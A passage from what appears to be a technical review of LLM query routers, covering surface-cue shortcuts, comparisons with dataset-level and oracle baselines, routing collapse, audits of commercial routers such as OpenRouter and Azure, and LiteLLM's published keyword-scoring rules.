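| 128 text patterns | 76.43 | 76.43 | 75.74 | 75.41 | 74.92 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 76.33 | 75.80 | 75.28 | 75.71 | 75.18 |
| MPNet (sentence encoder) | 74.96 | 74.81 | 74.69 | 74.92 | 74.63 |

Across the four kinds of rewording, the patterns lost an average of 0.81 points and Qwen lost 0.84. The patterns still had the highest average accuracy, 75.62%. Spelling errors did not change their score, presumably because a misspelt word usually has about the same length and the same capitalization.

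These losses look small partly because the routers started with only a small lead over always choosing the best single model. That baseline ignores the prompt and would score 73.50%, which is 2.93 points below the patterns' original result. Paraphrasing lowered the patterns' score by 1.51 points, about half of their lead. Qwen lost about two fifths of its lead and MPNet just under a quarter, though MPNet's lead was only half as large to begin with.

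Heavier damage gave similar results. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the letters, Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.28 points, about four fifths of its gain from routing. The patterns again lost about half of their gain.

A router can also keep its accuracy stable while switching between models that are equally likely to be right. The study therefore does not show that the pattern-based router makes the stable decisions that *RouterArena* measures.

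The researchers also reused each model's score on the original query instead of running the models on the reworded versions. This assumes that spelling errors and paraphrases don't affect any model's answer. If misspellings hurt a weak model more than a strong one, the best choice of model can change, and a router that kept its original choice would then be wrong.

### Where surface cues are weak

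The four benchmarks mix many sources, which surface cues can help tell apart. These cues do less well among questions of the same kind. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often models would solve about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, question length scored between 0.19 and 0.30 and word frequencies between 0.25 and 0.47, depending on the model. Both did worse than probes of the models' activations. The cues were therefore somewhat predictive even within a single source, but left most of the differences between problems unexplained.

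Milios and Pal saw a similar contrast when predicting costs. One of their baselines estimated each answer's length from simple prompt statistics. Going by their figures, it would save only about 1% over a fixed per-model estimate on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but about 22% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where the wording reveals the task.

Search systems provide a stronger counterexample. In *Adaptive Re-Ranking*, Genc, Korukluoglu and Allan (2026) built a router that chooses between three ways of finding documents. The one that needs the least compute uses BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. The other two add either a small, fast reranker or a large, slow one. A reranker is a neural network that processes the query together with each of the top 50 documents and then reorders them. As in model routing, the aim is to use more compute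 only when it helps.

Genc and colleagues ran all three methods on about 300,000 queries and labelled each query with the method that gave the best balance of quality and speed. About 60% did best with BM25 alone, and fewer than 12% needed the large reranker. They then compared the three groups of queries.

Average query length ranged only from 46.3 to 47.2 characters across the groups, and average word length only from 5.53 to 5.57 characters. Advanced vocabulary was also only weakly associated with the groups, with a Cramér's V of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that sent long or difficult-looking queries to the large reranker would have done little better than chance.

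Two of their examples show why. "Is levaquin an antibiotic" did best with the large reranker, while "what causes itching during exercise" did best with the small one. Both are short, plain medical questions, and nothing in their form suggests that one needs a larger reranker. Which reranker does best depends on which documents are in the collection and how they are worded.

Genc and colleagues also tried signals from the first search, such as the number of documents found and the gap between the top two scores. The strongest signal correlated at only 0.14 with whether reranking helped. On one collection of scientific claims, the score gap was much larger for queries that did not need reranking (9.98 compared with 2.97), but on a collection of financial questions it was almost the same for both groups.

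They conclude that the task needs a learned router, but the results from their own router only modestly support this. Their router, a BERT classifier, chose the labelled method for 65% of test queries. Always choosing BM25 would have scored about 60% if the test queries had the same mix of labels as the full dataset. The router also ranked documents better than a random choice of method on only five of eight datasets. The failure of simple cues therefore does not mean that a neural encoder can find better ones in the query.

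Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using searches of the Danish National Encyclopedia. Their most resource-intensive method has a language model write a hypothetical answer, then looks for articles that resemble it. They tested several routers on queries for which the choice of method mattered. Rules based on length, question marks and question words did slightly worse than always using that method. A classifier trained on surface features did better than always using it by 0.002 on a five-point quality scale, and the best classifier, which used short sequences of letters, did better by 0.011. Choosing the best method for every query would have improved the score by 0.475.

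In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, neural embeddings performed worse than surface features. One classifier fell 0.408 points below the fixed rule when it used embeddings. They suggest that embeddings discard differences in spelling and wording, which are weak clues to whether a keyword search will find a match. They argue that the query alone can't show whether the more resource-intensive method is necessary, because that depends on what is in the index. They propose a cascade that runs the less resource-intensive search first and the other only if the first finds nothing.

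Surface cues can score well when a query's wording reveals its label. In *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG*, Bansal and Agarwal (2026) trained classifiers to sort queries into factual questions, questions that require reasoning across documents, and requests for summaries. Classifiers using word frequencies achieved an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.897 for MiniLM embeddings and 0.788 for a set of 23 structural features, including length. Words such as "summarize" and "compare" often reveal the type of request.

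But these labels record the type of question, and Bansal and Agarwal did not test which search method answered each query best. They used earlier research to assign a method to each type, and they note that the best method also depends on the documents. If they had labelled each query by the method that worked, as Genc and colleagues did, the same words might have predicted the labels much less accurately.

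## Benchmark comparisons with routers that know only broad averages

A router can choose sensibly using only each model's average performance, without considering the difficulty of individual questions. The simplest such rule sends every query to the model with the best overall score. A finer rule sends each query to the best model for the dataset it came from. Neither rule separates hard questions from easy ones within a dataset, so a learned router that responds to difficulty should beat both.

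The learned routers that Hu and colleagues tested on RouterBench in 2024 did not clearly beat a random mixture of good models, although results on some tasks were promising. RouterBench also covers a narrow range of work. Huot and colleagues count 57 MMLU subjects among its 64 tasks.

### Sending each dataset to its best model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested nine published routing methods and a commercial router on two groups of newer models. The first group was 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters, run on 15 datasets. The second was 13 flagship models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, run on 10 datasets. They trained the published routers on 70% of the queries and tested them on the rest, repeating this with five random splits.

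One of their baselines, the Dataset Oracle, uses the single best model for each dataset. The table gives average accuracy across datasets, in percent.

| Rule | Small models | Flagship models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random model for each query | 48.79 | 53.45 |
| Best single model | 68.01 | 65.96 |
| Best learned router | 71.94 | 68.58 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.10 | 69.16 |
| Oracle router | 91.64 | 85.66 |

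The best learned router achieved about 77% of the Dataset Oracle's gain over the best single model on the first roster, and 82% on the second. In both cases it was a clustering router with 64 groups, which treats easy and hard questions in the same group alike. The more elaborate routers could in principle distinguish them, but none scored higher.

The Dataset Oracle has an unfair advantage because it uses each query's dataset label and the test results to pick models. Its lead of about one point therefore doesn't show that learned routers are worse than a realistic rule based on datasets. But the oracle router scored another 16 to 19 points above the Dataset Oracle, so a router that could predict which model would answer each question correctly had plenty of room to beat the Dataset Oracle.

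On a few datasets, learned routers outscored the best single model for the dataset. The clustering router scored 61.49% on KORBench's logic puzzles, where the best single model scored 58.27%. On ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, GraphRouter scored 86.31% and the best single model scored 77.17%. These routers must have used some differences between queries in the same dataset. Those differences may still have been in topic, since the clustering router had 64 groups for 15 datasets and could have put different kinds of puzzles in different groups.

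One router's costs show how closely its decisions could follow dataset boundaries. Li and colleagues had the matrix factorization router from RouteLLM choose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, with a threshold of 0.5. On competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and tool use, its cost and accuracy matched GPT-5's to the last reported digit, so it must have sent GPT-5 essentially all of those queries. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it cost about an eighth as much as GPT-5. Favoring Qwen there was a good decision because Qwen was more accurate on SimpleQA, but a rule based only on the dataset could have made the same choice.

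The routers did worst on the 410 test queries that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. The clustering router picked a model that answered correctly on 24.6% of these queries, and a learned router called EmbedLLM did so on 23.2%. Picking a model at random would succeed at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned something useful about these queries, but not much.

Li and colleagues also replaced the 7-billion-parameter encoder with an outdated sentence encoder and concluded that the choice of encoder has little influence. Two of the three routers they tested lost only 0.7 points. The clustering router lost 1.5 points, more than a third of its lead over the best single model, so the encoder mattered more to it than that conclusion suggests.

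### The routing plateau

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 21 routing methods, six encoders and five benchmarks. They tuned every method on the same validation data and scored each by the accuracy of the models it chose, ignoring cost. The leading methods scored so similarly that Lu and colleagues called the result the routing plateau. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over encoders, and differences in percentage points.

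| Benchmark | Best single model | Nearest neighbours | Best method | Spread of the top five | Best method's distance from the oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RouterBench | 80.27 | 80.39 | 80.39 | 0.04 | 11.3 |
| NineBy30k | 67.34 | 68.36 | 68.38 | 0.07 | 14.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 60.73 | 67.16 | 67.51 | 0.52 | 30.5 |
| R2Bench | 81.10 | 82.08 | 82.12 | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| SPROUT | 84.82 | 86.78 | 86.85 | 0.21 | 11.1 |

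The top five methods differed by 0.22 points on average, and Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among those they could test. Choosing the best encoder for each method helped little, since the best combinations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The leading methods also had similar scores when the score included cost.

The RouterBench figure for the best single model is inferred from TagRouter's results. With each of three encoders, TagRouter scored exactly 67.34% on NineBy30k and 81.10% on R2Bench. These are the scores of the best single models on those benchmarks, so TagRouter had almost certainly learned to send every query to one model. It scored 80.27% on RouterBench with all three encoders, so that is probably the best single model's score there.

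If so, the best method on RouterBench gained only 0.12 points by reading the query. On EmbedLLM it gained 6.78 points, which a router could not achieve by following the overall ranking of models. Lu and colleagues argue that routers mainly learn broad patterns in how capable the models are. These patterns look like one overall ranking on RouterBench and like a set of strengths in different areas on EmbedLLM.

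Lu and colleagues divided the NineBy30k test queries by subject and found that the leading routers scored close together within each of the four larger groups, so mixing subjects does not explain the plateau. The best router trailed the oracle by 6.5 points in mathematics and by 15.6 in reading comprehension and question answering. They did not report the best single model's score in each group, so the results don't show whether routers beat a fixed choice of model once the subject is known.

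### Errors on hard queries

Lu and colleagues call a query hard if no more than about 30% of the models answer it correctly, which means at most three of the nine models in NineBy30k. Their figures appear to leave out queries that every model fails. Hard queries made up 8.5% (SPROUT) to 43.2% (EmbedLLM) of the data, but accounted for 53.3% to 80.7% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. On queries that at least half of the models answered correctly, the best routers were only 2.8 to 5.7 points below the oracle.

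Part of this concentration follows from the definition of a hard query. If only three of nine models can answer a question, six of the nine possible choices are wrong. A random choice would succeed on 11% to 33% of hard NineBy30k queries, depending on how many models can answer them, and the nearest-neighbour router succeeded on 34%.

The routers' choices of model are better evidence. Routers used each model about as often on hard queries as on all queries, and they chose the top-ranked model far more often than any other. Correct answers to the hard queries were spread much more evenly across the models. A router that could predict when a normally weaker model would succeed should have sent the top-ranked model a smaller share of the hard queries.

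Routers with nearly equal accuracy often made different choices. Among 12 routers, some pairs picked different models for up to 70% of queries, but accuracy typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Most disagreements did not affect the outcome. On NineBy30k, the typical figures imply that in 1,000 disagreements, both routers would be right or both wrong about 855 times. In the remaining cases, only one router would be right, about 78 times for one and 67 for the other. Lu and colleagues call this error exchange.

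Lu and colleagues also measured how often a router gives a higher score to a model that answers a query correctly than to one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. On NineBy30k, the nearest-neighbour router reached 66.5% and the other 11 routers between 63.7% and 66.7%. A fixed ranking of models by overall accuracy would also beat 50%, but they do not report by how much, so these results can't show how much the routers learned about individual queries.

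### More data and larger encoders

The plateau could reflect too little training. To check, Lu and colleagues expanded the NineBy30k training set from about 23,000 queries to about 302,000, keeping the same nine models and test. They also tried a larger encoder and fine-tuning, which adjusts the encoder along with the rest of the router. Together, the three changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers from 68.14% to 69.38%.

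By itself, the larger encoder added only 0.13 points, while more data added 0.47 and fine-tuning added 0.42. More data and fine-tuning together added 1.19, so the extra queries helped most when the encoder was also fine-tuned. Even then, the routers were 13.27 points below the oracle on average. A nearest-neighbour router with the larger encoder and the extra data, but no fine-tuning, also reached 69.38%.

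Lu and colleagues conclude that routers may need evidence from a model's attempt at the task, such as the beginning of its answer. Their experiments support but do not establish this, because the larger encoder had only about 340 million parameters. A much larger model that worked on the problem before choosing might extract more from the same prompt.

### Nearest neighbours and unfamiliar datasets

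Nearest-neighbour routing performs about as well as learned routers in other tests too. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared the two approaches on ten sets of text queries and models. Li scored each router by the area under its curve of quality against cost, scaled so that 100 is the maximum. Averaging over the 100 nearest training queries scored 52.68, compared with 51.82 for a graph neural network and 50.18 for a router with an attention mechanism. A simple linear router scored slightly higher, at 53.14. Random routing scored 40.35 and the oracle 64.91.

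The number of neighbours made a large difference. With only 10, the average score fell to 49.23, and the router did worse than random on one set of models from the Qwen family. Consulting 100 neighbours blurs the differences between individual questions, but the benefit of steadier averages outweighed that loss of detail.

Li explains the success of nearest neighbours by a property called locality. If two queries x₁ and x₂ are less than a distance δ apart in the embedding space, then for every model m

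|u(x₁, m) − u(x₂, m)| < ε(δ)

Here u is the model's quality on the query minus its weighted cost, and ε(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does. Nearby queries therefore have similar results, and a router can safely reuse those results.

Close neighbours require a lot of data, however. In Li's analysis, the number of training queries needed to find neighbours within a distance δ grows in proportion to (1/δ)ᵈ, where d is the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Li estimates that d is between about 2 and 28 for RouterBench. If d is 10, halving the distance to the neighbours takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many queries, and ten times as many would bring them only about 21% closer. This may help explain why the much larger training set improved nearest-neighbour routing so little in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

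Li found that models' results agreed less on questions whose embeddings were further apart, even within a single dataset. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.815 on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and −0.875 on GSM8K (school mathematics). Embeddings therefore carry some information about which models will succeed, even among questions from the same dataset. The correlations overstate how much, because Li grouped pairs of questions by distance before measuring the trend, which averages away most of the variation between individual pairs.

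Testing a router on a different dataset from the one it was trained on is a more direct way to check for shortcuts. Li trained routers on one RouterBench dataset and tested them on others, for 36 combinations per method.

| Router | Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar dataset | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours (100) | 76.54 | 73.91 | 2.63 |
| Linear | 77.03 | 73.70 | 3.33 |
| Small neural network | 76.45 | 72.23 | 4.22 |
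| Attention | 76.71 | 72.19 | 4.52 |
| Linear matrix factorization | 76.63 | 69.96 | 6.67 |

Every router became less accurate for its cost, so each had learned something specific to its training dataset. Li suggests that nearest-neighbour routing lost least because it adapts to new queries by finding the most relevant examples. It may instead have fallen back on a general ranking of the models. If all the training examples are school mathematics problems, the 100 nearest neighbours of a question about everyday common sense are also mathematics problems, and averaging their results gives roughly the models' overall ranking. That ranking carries over well when the same models are strong on most datasets. Comparing the routers with a fixed ranking learned from the training dataset would distinguish the two explanations, but Li's test has no such baseline.

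### Routers that settle on one model

Lai and Ye (2026), in *When Routing Collapses*, studied routers that rely almost completely on the overall ranking of models. For each query, the router picked the model with the highest predicted quality within a spending limit. As the limit rose on RouterBench, the routers ended up sending nearly 100% of queries to GPT-4. The oracle, which picks the cheapest of the best-performing models for each query, sent fewer than 20% to GPT-4. Lai and Ye call this routing collapse. The routers also collapsed on their own training queries, so unfamiliar queries are not the main cause.

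With a generous limit, at least two models tied for the best result on 94.9% of queries. Lai and Ye at first argued that small prediction errors decide these near-ties and push the choice towards the strongest model. In support, they showed that adding random noise to the oracle's scores made it use GPT-4 more often. But unbiased noise can't by itself explain a GPT-4 share near 100%. If GPT-4 and five other models all answer correctly, equal noise gives each a one-in-six chance of coming first. A router that almost always picks GPT-4 must consistently score it higher, as it would after learning GPT-4's average. Their revised paper, retitled *When LLM Routers Overpay*, attributes the waste to a persistent bias towards expensive models when cheaper ones would do as well.

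The selection rule contributes too, because it doesn't reward spending less than the limit. If a router predicts a 95% chance of success for GPT-4 and 94% for a cheap model, it follows the rule by choosing GPT-4. The oracle uses the actual results, so when both answers are right, the models tie and it can choose the cheaper one.

Lai and Ye's router, EquiRouter, learns to rank the models for each query and to put the cheaper of two equally good ones first. In the revised tests on RouterBench, it matched GPT-4's quality for 89% of the cost of always using GPT-4. The best competing router did so for 97.5%, and most did not match GPT-4 at any cost. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, EquiRouter's accuracy was level with that of the other leading methods, so its advantage is lower cost.

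*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes routing collapse to noisy labels from single queries. It replaces them with average results for clusters of similar queries and reports better accuracy than competing routers on mathematics and coding. This method trains the router on broad averages by design, so the labels lose both the noise and any differences in difficulty between questions in the same cluster.

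Routers can also collapse to choosing the cheapest model for almost every query. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the correct label for 79.3% of 3,000 general-instruction test queries, and the routers picked it almost every time. The result was nearly the same whether a router received all 13 features, only the length features, or all but the length features. On medical exam questions, the collapsed router scored 39.2%, about 44 points below the oracle.

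These routers failed without relying on length, so a plateau or a collapse is not evidence of a shortcut. Adding "theorem" to a request for a poem might well change the decision of a router that sends all mathematics to GPT-4, but it would not affect a router that always picks GPT-4, because that router ignores the prompt. Neither responds to the difficulty of an individual question, and on a benchmark where GPT-4 is best at nearly everything, their accuracy could be almost identical. *Who Routes the Router* lists such unbalanced model rosters among the reasons routing benchmarks can mislead.

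### How much of the oracle's lead is luck

The gap between routers and the oracle also overstates how much routers could improve. If nine models each have an independent 20% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one will be right 87% of the time, so the oracle scores 87% on such questions. No router that chooses a model before seeing the answers can score more than 20% on average.

This kind of luck seems to be rare on NineBy30k, where the oracle kept about 93% of its lead over the best router when Lu and colleagues scored each model by the majority result of ten answers. But majority results can still overstate the oracle's accuracy. A model that answers a query correctly six times in ten counts as always right, although a user who calls it once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer. Scoring the oracle by the best model's success rate on each query would correct this.

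Repeated sampling also doesn't remove guesses that a model makes consistently. A model that can't work out the answer to a multiple-choice question may still pick option C all ten times, and C may be right. If nine such models each settle on one of four options at random, at least one will be right on 92% of questions. This success is stable, but a router could predict it only by learning which option each model arbitrarily picks. EmbedLLM has 112 models and many multiple-choice questions, so consistent guesses could account for a good part of its 30-point gap.

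## Audits of routers on the market

Most of the routers discussed so far come from research papers, but companies and open-source projects also offer ready-made ones. Outsiders can usually observe only which model such a router picks. Wang and colleagues audited six of these routers on August 25 and 26, 2026: OpenRouter, Microsoft's Azure Model Router, Not Diamond, vLLM Semantic Router, Nadir and OrcaRouter. Several let the customer choose between lower cost and better answers, so the audit covered 14 settings.

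Wang and colleagues sent each router the text of 800 queries, 100 from each of eight categories: coding, instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics, question answering, office work, tool use, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. They say the queries come from 17 benchmarks, although their list has 18. They noted which model each router chose, then ran that model themselves and graded the answer, so the same prices and grading applied to every router.

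The researchers again measured a query's difficulty as the share of 26 models that failed it. They ranked models by ability using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

### Gamma and adjusted mutual information

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma measures how well two orderings agree. In the audit, one ordering is the difficulty of the queries and the other is the ability of the models that the router chose for them. Consider every pair of queries that differ in both. A pair agrees if the harder query went to the stronger model, and disagrees if it went to the weaker one. Then

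γ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (agreeing pairs + disagreeing pairs)

Suppose four queries have difficulties of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and a router sends them to the weak, strong, weak and strong model in that order. Two of the six pairs don't count, because both queries went to the same model. In three of the other four, the harder query went to the strong model. The exception is the pair with difficulties of 0.3 and 0.6. Gamma is therefore (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = +0.5.

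Gamma suits routers with few models because it ignores ties. A two-model router that escalated exactly the hardest 10% of queries would have a gamma of 1, but the more familiar Spearman's rank correlation could not exceed about 0.52.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much knowing the source of a query helps predict which model the router will pick. It is 1 if the source determines the choice, and about 0 if knowing the source helps no more than it would after shuffling the router's choices among the queries. For example, if a router with two models sends 90% of one large benchmark to the first model and 90% of another to the second, AMI is about 0.53.

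### What the routers' choices followed

The first column of figures compares each setting's accuracy with that of a random router that spent the same amount on Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

| Router and setting | Accuracy against random (points) | Difficulty and model ability (γ) | Answer length and model cost (γ) | Source and model (AMI) | Difficulty and ability within a source (γ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
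| OpenRouter auto, medium | −5.5 | +0.08 | −0.24 | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | −4.0 | −0.16 | +0.02 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| OpenRouter auto, extra high | −3.3 | −0.01 | +0.08 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| OpenRouter beta, medium | −7.7 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.56 | −0.10 |
| OpenRouter beta, high | −8.8 | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| OpenRouter beta, extra high | −2.0 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.57 | +0.01 |
| Azure, balanced | −8.4 | +0.10 | +0.01 | 0.36 | +0.10 |
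| Azure, quality | −2.2 | +0.18 | −0.19 | 0.37 | −0.08 |
| Not Diamond, cost | −8.8 | +0.07 | +0.29 | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Not Diamond, quality | −4.1 | −0.12 | −0.25 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | −1.0 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 0.79 | +0.11 |
| Nadir, two tiers | −1.4 | +0.12 | +0.71 | 0.45 | +0.21 |
| Nadir, three tiers | −1.8 | +0.12 | +0.63 | 0.39 | +0.17 |
| OrcaRouter, adaptive | −10.5 | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.06 |

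No setting tracked difficulty closely. The highest gamma, +0.18 for Azure's quality setting, means that the harder query went to the stronger model in 59% of the counted pairs. In two settings, OpenRouter auto at high and Not Diamond at quality, harder queries tended to go to weaker models. Errors in the ability ranking can't explain these low figures. Wang and colleagues tried every ordering consistent with the uncertainty in the model scores, and no router's gamma exceeded +0.27 under any of them.

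A low gamma isn't a fault in a router that follows escalation gain instead. There is no sign that these routers did, since none was more accurate than random routing and some were less accurate.

Within a single source, the link to difficulty almost disappeared. For Azure's quality setting, it fell from +0.18 to −0.08, which suggests that the router's slight sensitivity to difficulty came from treating some benchmarks differently from others. Only Nadir's three-tier setting had a within-source link that exceeded zero by more than the margin of error (0.17 ± 0.16).

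Most routers' choices depended heavily on the source benchmark, with AMI ranging from 0.36 to 0.79 for all but OrcaRouter. Some dependence is unavoidable because some benchmarks are harder than others. A router with perfect information about difficulty, choosing between two models, had an AMI of 0.19 to 0.31. Azure's figures are only slightly higher, while Not Diamond's and vLLM's are roughly double or more.

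A high AMI doesn't show which feature of the prompt a router used. Queries from one benchmark share a topic, a layout and often a template, and any of these could have produced the pattern. Matching models to benchmarks could also be sensible if each model had its own specialty. Wang and colleagues looked for specialties by adding up to eight extra skills per model to the Rasch model, which predicts success from one ability score and one difficulty score. The extra skills reduced the average prediction error (in negative log-likelihood) only from 0.27 to 0.24, even though they were fitted to the evaluation results themselves. A router therefore had little to gain from sending each subject to a specialist among these 26 models.

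### Long answers and cheap models

Queries with longer answers tended to be harder (a gamma of +0.52), so a router that followed difficulty would usually send them to more expensive models. Five settings tended to send them to cheaper models, a pattern Wang and colleagues call length reversal. These were OpenRouter auto at medium, OpenRouter beta at medium and high, Azure at quality, and Not Diamond at quality. Another five tended to send them to more expensive models, and four showed no clear tendency.

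These figures measure answer length, not prompt length, so the audit provides no evidence that commercial routers favor long or short prompts.

A cheap model can be nearly as strong as an expensive one. Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 56 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 61 for Opus 5, and costs 96% less per query. A router that sends queries with long answers to a model like Flash therefore saves a lot of money and loses little accuracy. On its quality setting, Azure's router sent harder queries to slightly stronger models and still sent queries with longer answers to cheaper ones.

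Wang and colleagues attribute length reversal to the usual way of scoring routers by cost and accuracy, which rewards escalating queries that have short answers. If so, length reversal should be strongest where customers ask to save money, but Azure and Not Diamond both had it at their quality setting and not at their cheaper one. This doesn't support the explanation, though it doesn't refute it either, because the companies may change more than a cost penalty between settings.

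With two tiers, Nadir sent the query with the longer answer to the more expensive model in about 86% of the pairs that count. The link between its routing and query difficulty was too weak to distinguish from zero.

### How much the roster matters

None of the 14 settings beat the random router. OrcaRouter was the only one to fall more than ten points short, and vLLM's shortfall of 1.0 points was within its margin of error. Using Flash for every query is even simpler than random routing, and by the paper's figures it answered about 81% of the queries correctly for about $6 per thousand. Every audited setting cost more, from $9.54 to $119.87 per thousand, and none was more accurate.

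This comparison puts some routers at a disadvantage, because Google had released Flash only 12 days before the audit and they didn't offer it yet. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared those routers with random routing between two older models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. When each setting was compared with random routing between a pair it could have used, five were within the margin of error and the other nine still did worse.

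Much of the shortfall probably comes from which models the routers used rather than how they processed prompts. OrcaRouter spread the queries over 96 models, including an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Not Diamond used only five of its 132 models, but one was Mistral NeMo, which Wang and colleagues judged the weakest of the five. Nadir offered only Claude models, so its cheap tier had to be Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5, and other companies' models gave better value than either.

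Wang and colleagues also conclude that the roster is the more likely cause. They calculated that even with perfect knowledge of each query's difficulty, the best pair of models was always within one point of the accuracy of the best roster of any size. Flash and Opus 5 are 1.6 points apart overall, so choosing badly between them would usually reduce accuracy only slightly. An eight-point shortfall must come mainly from using other models.

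The accuracy figures therefore can't show how much harm surface cues did. A better test would shuffle each router's assignments of queries to models, while keeping the number of queries sent to each model the same. If accuracy didn't change, the router would have gained nothing from reading the prompts, however good its models were. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Limits of the audit

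OpenRouter's routers, which account for six of the 14 settings, choose models by popularity rather than by predicted difficulty. Wang and colleagues report that these routers classify a query by type of task, then choose among the models that OpenRouter's users called most for that type in the past seven days. Their weak link to difficulty is therefore expected.

vLLM Semantic Router, which routes by category and ignores cost, had an advantage in the accuracy test. Wang and colleagues supplied both the eight categories and each model's record in them, which came from their own training data. Routing by category also explains its AMI, the highest in the audit. If its classifier had put every query from a benchmark in the same category, AMI would have been 1, so the value of 0.79 means that it sometimes split a benchmark.

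OrcaRouter learns by trying models on live traffic and tracking the results. Wang and colleagues sent it 1,000 queries to learn from before the test, but it chooses among 187 models, so that was only about five queries per model. It may still have been trying out models during the test, which would explain why its choices followed neither the source nor the difficulty of the queries.

The queries were English benchmark questions, each sent on its own and answered once by each model. Customers' conversations often have many turns, and a model that answers a question wrongly once may answer it correctly on a second try. The routers also received less information than they might in practice. For the tool-use category, they received the request without descriptions of the available tools. For Humanity's Last Exam, the models could search the web and run Python code, but the routers' input did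 not include this information.

Wang and colleagues' audit excluded two well-known coding tools, Cursor and Factory, whose routers choose a model at each step of a session. It also excluded Amazon's router because it offered only outdated models. That router had escalated few simple coding requests in the tests by Kassem and colleagues. The market has also changed. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about a week after the audit's tests (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

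All six researchers work at Fastino Labs. According to LLM Reference's directory entry *Fastino Labs*, the company runs Pioneer, a platform for running and fine-tuning AI models. It therefore has a commercial interest in how customers choose models, although it is unclear whether it sells a router that competes with the ones it tested. The paper includes its own router, but presents it as a proof of concept and reports that it doesn't beat random routing either.

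An earlier test found that routers spent more on hard queries, which does not necessarily contradict the audit. In *RouterArena*, Lu and colleagues sorted 8,400 queries by how many of 42 models answered them correctly, and called a query hard if no more than four did. Azure's router, Not Diamond and GPT-5, which they treated as a router because OpenAI had built one into it, all spent much more on hard queries than on easy ones. But spending can rise without any change of model, because hard questions tend to produce longer answers. Lu and colleagues also note that Azure's router and GPT-5 relied heavily on reasoning models, which write at length. A router could therefore spend more on hard queries even if difficulty had little effect on its choice of model.

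### Routers with written rules

For some products, nobody has to infer the cues from behavior, because the developers publish them. LiteLLM makes software that connects companies to models from many providers. Its default router is a written rule that places each request in one of four tiers, and the operator assigns models to the tiers. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Auto Routing* lists seven signals, with these weights in its example configuration:

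| Signal | What the rule looks for | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code words | "function", "class", "api", "database" | 0.30 |
| Reasoning phrases | "step by step", "think through", "analyze" | 0.25 |
| Technical terms | "architecture", "distributed", "encryption" | 0.25 |
| Prompt length | Fewer than 15 tokens or more than 400 | 0.10 |
| Signs of a simple request | "what is", "define", greetings | 0.05 |
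| Several steps | "first" followed by "then", numbered steps | 0.03 |
| Several questions | More than one question mark | 0.02 |

LiteLLM's rule adds up the signals and compares the total with three boundaries, at 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60. Signs of an easy request lower the total. In LiteLLM's sample log, a seven-token prompt containing "what is" scores −0.15, which fits a deduction of 0.10 for being short and 0.05 for the phrase. That prompt goes to the lowest tier.

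With these weights, a very long prompt with no other signal scores at most 0.10, which is still in the lowest tier. Vocabulary matters much more than length. Any request with two reasoning phrases goes to the top tier regardless of its score, so "Think through what I should wear tomorrow, step by step" would go to the most capable model. "Is this contract valid?" contains none of the listed words and would presumably go to the cheapest model.

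LiteLLM's rule checks for reasoning phrases only in the user's latest message, so that a system prompt containing "think step by step" doesn't send every request in a session to the top tier. But it also counts code words and technical terms in the system prompt. A system prompt that describes a programming tool could therefore raise the score of every request, including a request to fix a typo.

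Operators can add their own rules. LiteLLM's sample configuration sends any message that mentions "kubernetes", a system for managing software on many computers, to the top tier. This is an explicit topic-keyword shortcut, although an operator who writes such a rule can also see and remove it.

Bifrost, which makes a competing product, uses almost the same scoring method. It gives code 30% of the weight, reasoning language and technical terms 25% each, and prompt length 10%, with longer prompts scoring higher.

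Prompt length can also affect routing for a reason unrelated to difficulty. In *Auto-Router*, a post on LiteLLM's blog, Lo gives the example of a trivial question asked 300,000 tokens into a coding session. That much text may exceed a small model's context window, so LiteLLM has an optional check that moves the request to a model with a large enough window. An audit of how often long prompts reach expensive models would have to separate these cases from misjudgments of difficulty.

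There is little evidence on how well the written rule works. In *AutoRouter*, Lo reports 90.8% accuracy on 240 prompts with the default settings, 95.2% after adjusting the signals to suit the traffic, and 94.9% when every prompt went to Claude Opus. Simple cues came close to the strong model or matched it. But Lo gives no figure for always using the cheapest model, which might also have done well, and does not state whether the rule was adjusted and tested on separate prompts.

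### Routers with learned cues

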